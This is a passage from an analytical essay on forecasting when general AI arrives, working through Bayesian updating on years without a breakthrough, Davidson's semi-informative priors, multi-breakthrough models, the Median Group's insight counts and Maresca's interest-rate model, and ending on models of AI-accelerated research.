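Working in continuous time removes the need to choose a trial length. The forecaster can describe her initial beliefs about λ with a gamma distribution, which gives each value a weight proportional to λ^(a − 1)·exp(−bλ). It is as if she had already seen a successes in b years, and her average estimate of the rate is a/b. The chance of t empty years at a given λ is exp(−λt). Multiplying the two gives her new weights:

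λ^(a − 1)·exp(−bλ) × exp(−λt) = λ^(a − 1)·exp(−(b + t)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with b + t in place of b. Her estimated rate after t years without a breakthrough is therefore a/(b + t), which falls as t grows.

The forecaster's estimate falls because years without a breakthrough shift weight from high values of λ to low ones. The search doesn't get harder in this model, since the true rate never changes. For the same reason, the forecaster in the earlier example who thought λ was either 1% or 9% would lower her average estimate from 5% to 3.5% after ten empty years.

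How fast the estimate falls depends on how sure the forecaster was initially. Each cell in the table below gives the estimated rate and the median remaining wait for forecasters who all start at 5%.

| Initial belief | At the start | After 20 empty years | After 60 empty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of 5% | 5%, 14 years | 5%, 14 years | 5%, 14 years |
| Fairly sure (a = 4, b = 80) | 5%, 15 years | 4%, 19 years | 2.9%, 26 years |
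| Very unsure (a = 1, b = 20) | 5%, 20 years | 2.5%, 40 years | 1.25%, 80 years |

The medians come from the chance of no breakthrough in the next s years, ((b + t)/(b + t + s))^a. If a is 1 and b is close to zero, this chance is approximately t/(t + s), the same form as the chance of no new record in Kortum's search model.

Open Philanthropy's full report on Davidson's forecast warns against expecting whatever has lasted seventy years to last about seventy more, though this formula implies it and people often reason that way. The report gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. Most buildings last much longer, so nobody should expect this one to fall down in another month. A larger b lets the forecaster include such background knowledge, which for general AI is that ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first few years.

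### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only annual reports on how much AI research there was and whether general AI existed yet. He calls that person's forecast a semi-informative prior. It uses common sense and the history of other technologies, but nothing about how AI works or what it can do.

His model generalises Laplace's rule by letting the forecaster choose four inputs: the start date, what counts as a trial, the probability that the first trial succeeds, and a number of "virtual successes", which has the same role as a in the gamma distribution. If the first-trial probability is 1/m and there are v virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is:

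1 / (m + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where m is 2 and v is 1.

Davidson chose v by asking how much a run of failures should change a forecaster's estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1 in 100, and a hundred trials then fail. With v at 0.1, the probability for the next trial falls to 1 in 1,100, which he thought was too large a drop because the failures were only mildly surprising. With v at 10, it falls only to 1 in 110, which he thought was too small a drop. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1, and mostly used 1, which gives a probability of 1 in 200.

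The first-trial probability affects the answer most. Davidson chose it by looking at four reference classes, counting each calendar year as a trial.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson thought it was |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic reading | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
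| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The eleven examples in the first class took a median of 75 years. All of them succeeded, so Davidson used a lower figure to allow for the selection of successes. He called all four arguments "fairly weak" and thought reasonable people could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. His range was 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300. With one virtual success, that best guess gives a 25% chance of general AI within the first hundred years of research and a 50% chance within the first 299.

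After the 64 failures to the end of 2020, the chance of success in the next year is 1/364. The chance of failure in all of the next sixteen years is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. The terms cancel as before, and the chance of general AI by the end of 2036 is:

1 − 363/379 = 4.2%

Suppose we redo this at the end of 2026, with seventy failures. The chance of success in the ten years left until the end of 2036 is 1 − 369/379, or 2.6%. Almost all of the fall comes from having six fewer years. Over a full sixteen years, to the end of 2042, the chance is still 4.2%. The next table gives the chance of success within sixteen years for other first-trial probabilities.

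| First-trial probability | With no failures yet | After 64 failures | After 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% | 18% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The lack of a breakthrough so far should greatly lower an initially optimistic forecast but barely change a sceptical one. Davidson concluded that this record cannot justify a very low probability of general AI by 2036. Anyone who puts that probability at 1% must have believed from the start that general AI would take many hundreds of years.

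The start date matters fairly little. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, starting in 1956 gives a 4.2% chance of general AI by 2036. Starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises the chance to 4.8%, and starting in 1650, when philosophers were trying to reduce rational thought to symbols, lowers it to 2.3%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since then, gives only 0.2%, but this treats a year in ancient Egypt as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years before 1956 counted as between 139 and 220 modern ones, and the chance by 2036 was about 3%.

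### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year is a poor measure of effort in a fast-growing field, so Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He assumed that his calendar-year probabilities suited a field growing at 4.3% a year, the rate at which American research effort as a whole had grown. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, and at that pace each year contains about 2.5 times as many trials. The 64 years of failure then count as 159 trials and the sixteen years to 2036 count as 40, so the chance of success by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. This is almost double the calendar-year estimate because the first-trial probability is so low that the extra failures reduce the chance much less than the extra attempts raise it.

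For computing power, Davidson defined a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount that anyone had used to develop a single AI system. To compare these increases with research, he used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, 44-fold in seven years. That is equivalent to five and a half doublings of computing power. Total research effort doubled about once in the same period, so he treated five doublings of computing power as equivalent to one doubling of research.

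He assumed that the price of computing would fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, and that the largest training run would by then cost either $100 million or $100 billion. These assumptions gave a 7% chance of general AI by 2036 with the smaller budget and 13% with the larger one. He averaged these with higher results from models that compare AI training with the computation in a human childhood or in all of evolution, and arrived at 15%. The smaller budget was out of date within about two years, since Sam Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

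### The central estimate of 8%

To combine these versions, Davidson used a hyperprior, a set of initial weights on rival models. In his central case, he put 30% on each of the three kinds of trial and 10% on general AI being impossible. He put 85% on the 1956 start date and 15% on 2000. Models that made general AI more likely before 2020 then lost weight because it had not arrived. For example, a forecaster might start with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. After 64 years without success, the weights are 7%, 36% and 56%, and the chance of success by 2036 is 5.4%. If the weights had stayed equal, the chance would be 9.5%.

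Davidson uses the example of a red button to argue for changing the weights. Someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the button is dead, and a 50% chance that it makes a sound on half of all presses. If she never changes those weights, she gives each press a 25% chance of making a sound, and three silent presses in a row a 42% chance. That contradicts her belief that there is a 50% chance the button will never make a sound.

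In 2021, Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of general AI by the end of 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. His most conservative inputs gave 1% by 2036, and his most aggressive gave 18%. He noted that some readers might be able to rule out general AI before the end of 2025 by looking at existing systems, which would lower the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. By his definition, 2025 did pass without general AI, so his central case would have given 4.6% at the start of 2026. That figure still relies on his 2021 assumptions about how fast research and computing power would grow.

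Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) identifies the choice of reference classes as the most important and most subjective part of Davidson's model, because those classes determine the first-trial probability, which strongly affects the conclusion. Epoch AI also repeats several weaknesses that Davidson admits, including that the model assumes a constant chance of success in each trial and leaves out evidence about how close AI is to being general. Davidson thought that leaving out this evidence made his near-term probabilities too high, because the systems of 2021 were far from general AI, but by 2026 the omission may well make them too low.

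In a 2023 review of several forecasts, Epoch AI reported that Davidson's forecast had a median after 2100. A model that starts from the computing power of the human brain had a median of 2052, and Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave 2043 based on judgement. The forecasters all had access to the same history of failure, and much of the gap comes from evidence that Davidson deliberately left out.

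### When the approach might never work

With a gamma prior, the breakthrough is certain to arrive eventually. Someone who doubts that an approach can work at all needs a different model. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) studies players who divide their effort between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one that is either good or bad. A good risky option produces successes at arrival rate λ, while a bad one never produces any.

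Let q be the probability that the approach can work. Over a short interval of length δ without success, Bayes' rule changes it to:

q(1 − λδ) / (1 − qλδ)

As a result, q falls at a rate of λq(1 − q) a year, which is fastest when q is 50%. Over t years without a breakthrough, the odds, q/(1 − q), are multiplied by exp(−λt).

Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that an approach can work, and that λ is 5% a year if it can. The odds that it can work start at 4 to 1. After twenty years of failure they are 4 × exp(−1), or about 1.5 to 1, so the forecaster should still be about 60% sure. The chance of a breakthrough in the next twenty years falls from 51% at the start to 38%. The odds reach 1 to 1 after almost 28 years of failure.

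More laboratories would settle the question sooner. If ten laboratories try the same approach, each with a 5% success rate per year, two years of failure lower the forecaster's belief as much as twenty years of failure at one laboratory.

Davidson's 10% chance that general AI is impossible works the same way. Had he started it at 20%, the 64 failures would have raised it to 67% with a first-trial probability of 1/10, but to only 23% with 1/300, because that many failures would then be unsurprising. He kept the initial chance low partly because human brains show that general intelligence is possible. Brains don't show that any particular approach to building it will work, so a forecaster can reasonably give a much higher chance that a given approach will never work.

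### When researchers give up

The players in this model also have to decide when to stop. A 2004 version of the paper by Keller and colleagues gives the belief at which N players who cooperate should abandon the risky option. If the safe option pays s a year, a good risky one pays g a year on average, and the interest rate is r, they should stop when q falls to:

rs / ((r + Nλ)(g − s) + rs)

Suppose a laboratory can earn $1 million a year from existing methods or an average of $5 million a year from a new approach that works, and that λ and the interest rate are both 5%. A laboratory on its own should give up when q falls to 11%. If q started at 80%, it would take 69 years to fall that far. Ten cooperating laboratories should persist until q is about 2%, because all of them benefit if any one succeeds, but they would reach that point in just over ten years.

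Laboratories that don't cooperate are tempted to let others pay for experiments that everyone learns from. Keller and colleagues found that this leads to too little experimentation. When all the laboratories follow the same strategy, they stop once the probability that the approach works falls to 11%, as a single laboratory would, so they are more likely than cooperating laboratories to abandon an approach that works.

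Firms in a race can respond to failure in a similar way. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models competitors who do not know how hard an invention is. As time passes without success, they become more pessimistic, spend less on research and may leave the race. More rivals tend to make each firm spend more at a given level of pessimism, but they also change how quickly firms become pessimistic.

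A forecaster needs to know how many serious attempts were made in each year without a breakthrough, because counting calendar years alone can be misleading. If most researchers abandoned an approach after ten years, the next thirty years without a breakthrough provide almost no evidence about whether it works. Neural networks, for example, spent long periods out of favour, when few people were testing whether they could do what they do now.

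### Partial successes

Davidson's isolated forecaster learns each year only that general AI does not yet exist. A year in which researchers solve a problem that had been open for decades counts as a failure, the same as a year with no progress. Davidson deliberately left out such progress because using it would require contestable judgements about how much work remains.

Patent-race models that assume an exponential wait leave out the effect of past research on the chance of success. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) lets each firm's past research improve its chances, and under some conditions the firm that is behind works to catch up. In such a race, the chance of success can keep rising while nobody succeeds.

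Progress can also show how hard the remaining work is. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) models a race in which nobody knows the true arrival rate. When one firm completes an intermediate stage, its rival is now behind but also has reason to think the project is easier than it feared, and this encouragement can outweigh the setback.

Completing an intermediate step can change a forecast more than years of failure do. Suppose a project has an intermediate step and a final step with the same arrival rate, which is equally likely to be 2% or 10% a year. If somebody completes the intermediate step after five years, that result is 5 × exp(−0.4), or about 3.4, times as likely at the higher rate, so the estimated rate for the final step rises from 6% to 8.2%. A forecaster who recorded only whether the project was complete would have counted five years of failure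 and lowered the estimate.

The example assumes that the two steps are equally hard. If researchers did the easier step first, a forecaster can infer much less from their success about the remaining step. The forecaster may also not hear about that success. Choi suggests that his model could explain why firms sometimes shelve an innovation. One plausible reason is that announcing it would encourage their rivals.

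### Deciding whether general AI has arrived

All of these calculations require someone to judge whether general AI arrived in each year. Because Davidson's definition limits the cost, a system that could do the work at ten times the price of a human would count as a failure for him but a success for a forecaster who looks only at capability. Open Philanthropy lists other ways to define general AI, such as automating a long list of occupations or reaching human level in each branch of AI research.

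*Timelines to Transformative AI* notes that AI will transform society only once enough people adopt it. A forecaster waiting for that transformation might therefore record several more years without it after a laboratory had succeeded in developing the technology.

A definition that changes over time causes a worse problem. If people raise the standard whenever a system is about to meet it, they will record a failure every year whatever the true rate of arrival is, so the failures are no evidence about that rate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people would have refused to recognise general AI if it had arrived. The ten years without a recorded arrival, which favoured an annual rate of 2% over 10% by 2.2 to 1, then favour it by only 1.3 to 1. People can also lower the standard and announce an arrival that earlier forecasters would have counted as a failure.

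Fixing the definition in advance avoids this, but Davidson's method is too imprecise to benefit fully from it. He concedes that he would probably make the same judgements about reference classes if the goal were slightly easier or harder. His 8% probability therefore applies to a range of milestones, some of which could arrive years before others.

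## What changes when several breakthroughs are needed?

If general AI needs several breakthroughs instead of one, the wait will be longer but more predictable relative to its length, because short waits for some breakthroughs offset long waits for others. The same averaging made growth steady in an economy with many small innovations. Averaging improves predictability much less when the forecaster doesn't know the arrival rate or the number of breakthroughs.

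### One after another

Suppose general AI needs k breakthroughs, each with arrival rate λ, and nobody can start looking for one until somebody has made the one before it. The total wait is the sum of k independent exponential waits, each with a mean of 1/λ and a variance of 1/λ². Both add up, so:

mean = k/λ

standard deviation = √k/λ

The relative spread, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is therefore 1/√k.

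To find the chance that general AI arrives by time t, we need the chance that at least k breakthroughs happen by then. The chance of none is exp(−λt). For there to be exactly one, it must happen at some time s, with nothing in the remaining t − s years. That has a probability density of λ·exp(−λs) × exp(−λ(t − s)), which is λ·exp(−λt) whatever s is. Adding this up over all values of s from 0 to t gives λt·exp(−λt). Repeating the argument gives (λt)²/2!·exp(−λt) for exactly two, and so on. Subtracting the chances of every number below k from 1 leaves:

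P(T ≤ t) = 1 − exp(−λt)·(1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

The table uses a rate of 0.3 a year, or 30%.

| Breakthroughs needed | Mean wait | Median wait | 5th to 95th percentile | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 years | 2.3 years | 0.2 to 10 years | 78% |
| 2 | 6.7 years | 5.6 years | 1.2 to 16 years | 44% |
| 5 | 16.7 years | 15.6 years | 6.6 to 31 years | 2% |
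| 10 | 33.3 years | 32.2 years | 18 to 52 years | practically zero |

With one breakthrough, the 95th percentile is 58 times the 5th. With five, it is less than five times the 5th.

Needing more breakthroughs reduces the chance of general AI most in the near term, especially if the rate is low. At the 5% rate from the earlier examples, one breakthrough has a 22% chance of arriving within five years, but two in succession have less than a 3% chance. Two forecasters who agree on λ can therefore disagree greatly about the next few years if only one of them thinks general AI needs a second breakthrough.

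When general AI needs several breakthroughs, its arrival rate rises with time, so the total wait is not memoryless. Suppose a forecaster knows that it takes five breakthroughs at 0.3 a year, but hears only whether general AI exists. The forecaster should think its arrival rate is almost zero at first. If it has not arrived after ten years, the rate is 6% a year, and after twenty years it is 14%, because researchers have probably completed most of the steps by then. Years of failure raise the estimate here because the difficulty is known, whereas in Davidson's model they lower it because they suggest that the task is hard.

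These results also assume that the breakthroughs are equally hard. If four have a rate of 0.3 per year and the fifth has a rate of 0.02, the mean wait is 63 years and the standard deviation is 50. The standard deviation is then 80% of the mean, compared with 45% for five equally hard breakthroughs, because the hardest one accounts for most of the wait.

### All at once

Researchers may not have to make the breakthroughs in order. If they can look for all five at once, each with a rate of 0.3, the first success comes at a combined rate of 1.5 a year, after eight months on average. Four searches remain, with a combined rate of 1.2, then three, and so on. The mean wait for all five is:

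(1/λ) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 7.6 years

This is less than half of the 16.7 years that they would take if pursued one after another. The sum in brackets also gave the expected number of records in Kortum's search model. It grows slowly, so doubling the number of breakthroughs to ten adds only about two years. The wait between the fourth breakthrough and the fifth is 3.3 years on average, almost half of the total.

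But running five searches at a rate of 0.3 each takes five times as many researchers as running one, if the rate is proportional to their number. Dividing the original researchers among the five searches gives each a rate of 0.06. If researchers join another search when theirs succeeds, the combined rate stays at 0.3 and the mean wait is again 16.7 years. If they don't move, the mean wait is 38 years. Searching in parallel saves time without extra researchers only if large teams are less productive per person. Under the square-root rule from the earlier budget example, dividing the researchers and moving them after each success would cut the mean wait to 10.8 years.

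One forecast of whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer, works in a similar way. As Epoch AI describes it, the technology arrives once four ingredients are all in place: enough computing power, a project that can afford it, sufficiently detailed brain scans, and enough neuroscience to interpret them. The model repeatedly draws an arrival date for each ingredient and records the latest of the four. The median of the recorded dates is 2064.

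The model draws the four dates independently, but Epoch AI notes that better scanning would probably speed up neuroscience. This assumption matters a great deal when every ingredient is necessary. If each had a 50% chance of arriving by a given year, the chance of having all four by then would be about 6% if they were independent and 50% if they always arrived together. Independence had the opposite effect with ten laboratories looking for the same breakthrough, raising the chance of success because only one had to succeed.

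### When the rate is unknown

The relative spread of 1/√k applies only if the forecaster knows the rate. Suppose she thinks every breakthrough has the same rate, which is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5 a year. Five successive breakthroughs would then take an average of 50 years at the slower rate or 10 at the faster one, and twenty would take 200 or 40. Requiring more breakthroughs reduces the relative spread due to chance, but the average wait is still five times as long at the slower rate.

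The variance of her forecast has two parts. For a given rate it is k/λ², which averages 52k over the two rates. The disagreement between the two means, 10k and 2k, adds a variance of 16k². Dividing the total by the square of the overall mean, 6k, gives:

(relative spread)² = 1.44/k + 0.44

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second doesn't depend on k. The second term would disappear if each breakthrough had its own rate, drawn independently of the others.

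| Breakthroughs needed | Relative spread if the rate is known | If each has its own rate, 0.1 or 0.5 | If all share one rate, 0.1 or 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 137% | 137% |
| 5 | 45% | 61% | 86% |
| 20 | 22% | 31% | 72% |
| 100 | 10% | 14% | 68% |

If general AI needs twenty breakthroughs that all arrive at the same rate, her mean forecast is 120 years. This mean is a poor guide to what she expects, because almost all of her probability lies around 40 years or around 200. She thinks there is only about a 1% chance that general AI arrives between 70 and 120 years from now.

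In practice, the rates are probably correlated. The same researchers would look for most of the breakthroughs, with the same tools and funding, and a forecaster who misjudges how hard one is has probably misjudged the others in the same direction. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad range of dates, because giving a narrow range implies that equally well-informed people have little chance of being right. This argument still applies when the problem is divided into steps if the experts disagree about something that affects every step.

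Completed steps, however, can be strong evidence about the rate of breakthroughs. Five breakthroughs in ten years would be 57 times as likely at a rate of 0.5 a year as at 0.1, so a forecaster who started with equal weight on the two rates would be 98% sure of the higher one. Someone waiting for a single breakthrough gets no such evidence until it happens. But to use this evidence, a forecaster has to recognise which advances are steps towards general AI.

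### The Median Group's list of insights

In 2018, the Median Group, a small research group, tried to forecast AI by counting breakthroughs. It listed major technical insights in the history of AI and built an interactive model around the list. The group defined insights as fundamental advances in understanding that improve what AI can do without using more resources. It assumed that computing power alone would not be enough to produce general AI.

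According to Epoch AI, the model uses discoveries judged at least as significant as LSTMs, a 1997 neural network design that made it easier to learn from long sequences. The group fitted a straight line to the number of these discoveries since 1945 and assumed they would keep accumulating at the same pace. The user then supplies a belief about what share of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made.

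If researchers took 73 years, from 1945 to 2018, to find a share s of the insights needed for general AI, finding the rest at the same pace will take 73 × (1 − s)/s years. The arrival date therefore depends almost entirely on s.

| Share found by 2018 | Last insight arrives |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2026 |
| 80% | 2036 |
| 50% | 2091 |
| 10% | 2675 |

The user can enter a specific belief about the share or choose a Pareto distribution, the thick-tailed distribution that Kortum used for the quality of ideas. In Epoch AI's summary, the model gives general or transformative AI a 4% chance of arriving by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, and the median arrival date is after the year 3000.

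We can roughly reproduce these figures by assuming that the chance of needing more than x times the insights already found is x^(−β). The chance that general AI has not arrived t years after 2018 is then:

(73 / (73 + t))^β

With β at 0.23, this gives a 3% chance by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 16% by 2100. It also implies a 59% chance that researchers had found less than a tenth of the necessary insights by 2018, and only a 15% chance that they had found more than half. The median is distant because of this belief about the share of insights already found. The belief cannot be checked against the list, which contains only insights that have been found.

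The formula has the same form as the chance of no breakthrough under a gamma prior, with β in place of a and with b close to zero. So a forecaster who counts insights in this way gets the same dates as one who has already waited 73 years for a single breakthrough that arrives at an unknown rate.

Epoch AI questions the assumption that insights accumulate in a straight line. This assumption is too optimistic if researchers found the easiest insights first, and too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery. If the cumulative number of insights instead grew by 5% a year from 2018, and β stayed at 0.23, the median date would be about 2080 rather than some time after 3400.

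Epoch AI asked eight of its staff how likely it was that each of five models had essentially accurate assumptions. They gave the insights model an average weight of 3%, with individual weights ranging from zero to 15%. Davidson's model averaged 28%, and one based on the computing power of the brain averaged 50%. Epoch AI warns against taking these opinions too literally.

### What counts as one insight?

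Another group could set the bar higher or lower than LSTMs. Gries and Naudé's history of AI, for example, includes only two breakthroughs. If the number of insights grows linearly at either bar, the choice doesn't affect the expected date. With a bar low enough to count ten times as many past insights, ten times as many would also arrive each year and, if the share already found is the same, ten times as many would be left to find.

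The number of breakthroughs counted changes how precise the forecast appears. Suppose researchers found half of the insights needed for general AI between 1945 and 2018, and that insights arrive independently at a known rate. If 20 remain, finding them will take 73 years on average, with a standard deviation of 16 years. If a more detailed list divides the same remaining work into 200 insights, the mean is still 73 years but the standard deviation falls to 5, even though the longer list contains no new information about general AI. Small insights also tend to follow from the same large one, and when they do, they are not independent and the true uncertainty has not fallen.

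A count of past insights will also miss some recent ones, because people often take years to realise that an insight was important. If one insight arrived each year, and recognition took ten years on average with an exponential delay, a list compiled today would contain about 3.7 of the ten from the last decade and 7.7 of the ten from the decade before. Discovery would seem to be slowing even though its rate was constant. For example, researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, in 2017, and anyone compiling a list a year later had seen only the beginning of its influence.

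A list of past insights can also exaggerate progress towards general AI. It contains the insights behind existing AI, some of which may be unnecessary for general AI or belong to an approach that cannot produce it. A forecaster who counts those as completed steps will overestimate the share of necessary insights already found.

Forecasters could reduce both problems by defining in advance what counts as an insight, then recording new ones for a decade before estimating the rate. This would not show how many insights remain, because that number can't be inferred from the pace of past ones.

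### An unknown number of breakthroughs

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) treats the number of breakthroughs as unknown. In this model, transformative AI arrives after k breakthroughs of varying difficulty, where k can be any whole number between a minimum and a maximum. Maresca uses the breakthroughs to get a probability of arrival for each year, in order to study how people would save and lend if they expected transformative AI.

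Uncertainty about k, the number of breakthroughs needed, greatly affects the chance of early arrival. If k is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 9, and breakthroughs occur at a rate of 0.3 a year, the mean wait is 16.7 years, the same as when k is known to be 5. But the chance of arrival within five years rises from 2% to 17%, mostly because one or two breakthroughs might be enough. The standard deviation rises from 7.5 to 11.4 years.

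Maresca counts each month as a trial. If every trial has the same chance of success p, the chance that the kth breakthrough happens in month m is:

C(m − 1, k − 1) · p^k · (1 − p)^(m − k)

Here C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to place the first k − 1 successes among the first m − 1 months. The formula gives the negative binomial distribution, the monthly counterpart of the continuous formula for successive breakthroughs. If p is 2.5% a month and k is 5, the mean wait is 200 months, or 16.7 years.

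The negative beta-binomial distribution adds uncertainty about p by drawing it from a beta distribution, which covers numbers between 0 and 1. For instance, a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 78 also has a mean of 2.5%, but allows values well above and below that mean.

| Wait for five breakthroughs | p known to be 2.5% a month | p uncertain, averaging 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 15.6 years | 18 years |
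| Mean | 17 years | 33 years |
| 95th percentile | 31 years | 98 years |

Maresca chose this distribution because breakthroughs differ in difficulty. In its standard form, however, a single draw of p applies to all k breakthroughs, so they are all equally hard, as in the example where the rate was either 0.1 for every breakthrough or 0.5 for every breakthrough. To make some easy and others hard, a forecaster would have to draw a separate p for each, and much of the extra uncertainty would then average out.

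Maresca also cuts the distribution off at 60 years to keep the computation manageable, and adds the remaining probability to the chance that transformative AI never arrives. In the example with uncertain p, this would treat the 11% chance of a wait longer than 60 years as a chance that it never arrives. That probably has little effect on next year's interest rate, but it makes the distribution unsuitable as a forecast for the next century.

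### Interest rates and borrowed dates

The households in Maresca's model update their beliefs passively. Each year without transformative AI, they rule out that year and raise the probabilities of the remaining possibilities proportionally. They do not observe individual breakthroughs. If general AI required five breakthroughs arriving at a known rate of 0.3 per year, a passive household that had seen ten years pass without it would put the chance of its arrival in the next five years at 35%. A household that could count breakthroughs would put it at 2% if none had occurred and 78% if four had. Maresca suggests extending the model to include this kind of active learning.

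When transformative AI arrives in the model, annual productivity growth rises from 1.8% to 30%, and AI replaces all human labour. Each household then receives a share of the AI labour that depends on its wealth at that moment. Households therefore save more to try to be richer than the others when AI arrives, but none gets ahead because they all do the same. They also lend money only at a high interest rate, because owning capital gives them a better claim on AI labour.

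Maresca chose the distribution's parameters to match two existing forecasts, one by Ajeya Cotra, who developed the forecast based on the brain's computing power while at Open Philanthropy, and one from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. The table gives the resulting interest rates in the first year. Competition here means that AI labour goes to households in proportion to their wealth.

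| | Cotra's dates | Metaculus's dates |
|---|---|---|
| One-year rate without competition | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| One-year rate with competition | 9.85% | 16.34% |
| Thirty-year rate without competition | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| Thirty-year rate with competition | 12.22% | 12.47% |

The one-year rates of roughly 10% and 16% differ because Metaculus puts more probability on the next few years. Without competition, the same difference in dates hardly affects the one-year rate. To infer people's expected dates from interest rates, an economist would therefore first have to know how those people expect AI labour to be shared out.

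Households in the model also save about 80% of output at first, which Maresca admits is extreme. This saving does not bring transformative AI any closer, because the arrival probabilities are fixed in advance. Maresca acknowledges that private investment in research could affect the pace of AI development, as it does in the patent-race models.

Maresca fitted the number and difficulty of the breakthroughs to the forecasters' dates, so the interest rates follow from those dates and are not evidence for them. Citing the model as independent support for Cotra or Metaculus would therefore be circular. A good fit also does not show that transformative AI needs several breakthroughs, because a flexible distribution can match a forecast made without considering breakthroughs. Cotra's forecast came mainly from extrapolating computing power.

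The two forecasts may not be independent either. According to Epoch AI, Cotra's median in 2022 was 2040 and Metaculus's was 2039. *Timelines to Transformative AI* warns that such similarities can come from information cascades, in which people adopt a view partly because others already hold it. If some Metaculus users had read Cotra's work before predicting, her reasoning influenced both forecasts.

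## What happens to the date if AI speeds up the search?

AI companies now use AI for much of their own research. If AI helps them find breakthroughs as well as write code, breakthroughs will arrive faster as AI improves, and a forecast based on a constant rate will put general AI too late. The size of the error depends on how fast the rate grows, and on whether AI contributes new concepts or only does more of the existing kinds of work.

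### A growing arrival rate

Suppose the arrival rate is λ₀ today and grows continuously at a rate g, so that it is λ₀·exp(gt) after t years. The formula for a constant rate still works if we replace λt with the rate added up over the t years. For exponential growth, that total is λ₀(exp(gt) − 1)/g, so:

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − exp(−λ₀(exp(gt) − 1)/g)

If the breakthrough rate starts at λ₀ and grows exponentially at rate g, the median wait is ln(1 + g·ln 2/λ₀)/g. With a starting rate of 3% a year that doubles every two years, g is 0.35 and the median wait is 6.3 years. If the rate stayed at 3%, the median wait would be 23 years.

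| | Constant 3% | Doubles every two years | Doubles twice, then stays at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1.7 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| Median | 23 years | 6.3 years | 7.6 years |
| 95th percentile | 100 years | 10 years | 27 years |
| Chance within five years | 14% | 33% | 32% |

Growth in the rate hardly changes the 5th percentile because the rate has had little time to rise by then. It mainly makes long waits very unlikely. If the rate keeps doubling, the 95th percentile is about 8 times the 5th, compared with 58 times at any constant rate. If growth stops after four years, perhaps because laboratories run out of computing power, the median is only about a year later, but long waits become possible again.

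The starting rate, λ₀, also matters less when the rate grows. Lowering a constant rate from 3% to 0.3% lengthens the median wait from 23 years to 231. If the rate doubles every two years, the same change lengthens the median wait only from 6.3 years to 12.7. If it doubles every five years, the medians are 10 and 25 years. A forecaster who expects rapid growth can therefore be very unsure of λ₀ and still give a fairly narrow range of dates, provided that λ₀ is not zero. If a necessary component doesn't exist yet, λ₀ is zero and doubling doesn't raise it.

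Each year of failure also becomes more informative than the last, because it contains more attempts. If the rate doubles every two years, ten years without a breakthrough are as informative as 89 years at the starting rate. Those ten years would favour a starting rate of 0.3% a year over one of 3% by 11 to 1, compared with only 1.3 to 1 if the rate stayed constant.

### When better AI does more research

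The formula takes the growth of the rate as given. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop that could produce such growth, in which better AI adds to the research workforce and the larger workforce makes better AI. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Tom Davidson and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

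Their model has two quantities, software quality A and effective research labour E:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) · E^a

Here a measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of software quality, E^a / A^b. Once AI does all the research, the workforce E is proportional to software quality A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(a−b).

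Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, r = a/b. If r is above 1, each improvement adds more to the workforce than to the difficulty, and growth speeds up. If r is 1, growth continues at the same rate, and if r is below 1, it slows down.

Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The averages are 1.40 for a and 1.01 for b. With these values, doubling A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

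The result is very sensitive to r. The next table keeps b at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| Returns to research effort, r | Time for nine doublings (a 512-fold improvement) |
|---|---|
| 0.73 | 8 years |
| 1 | 3.4 years |
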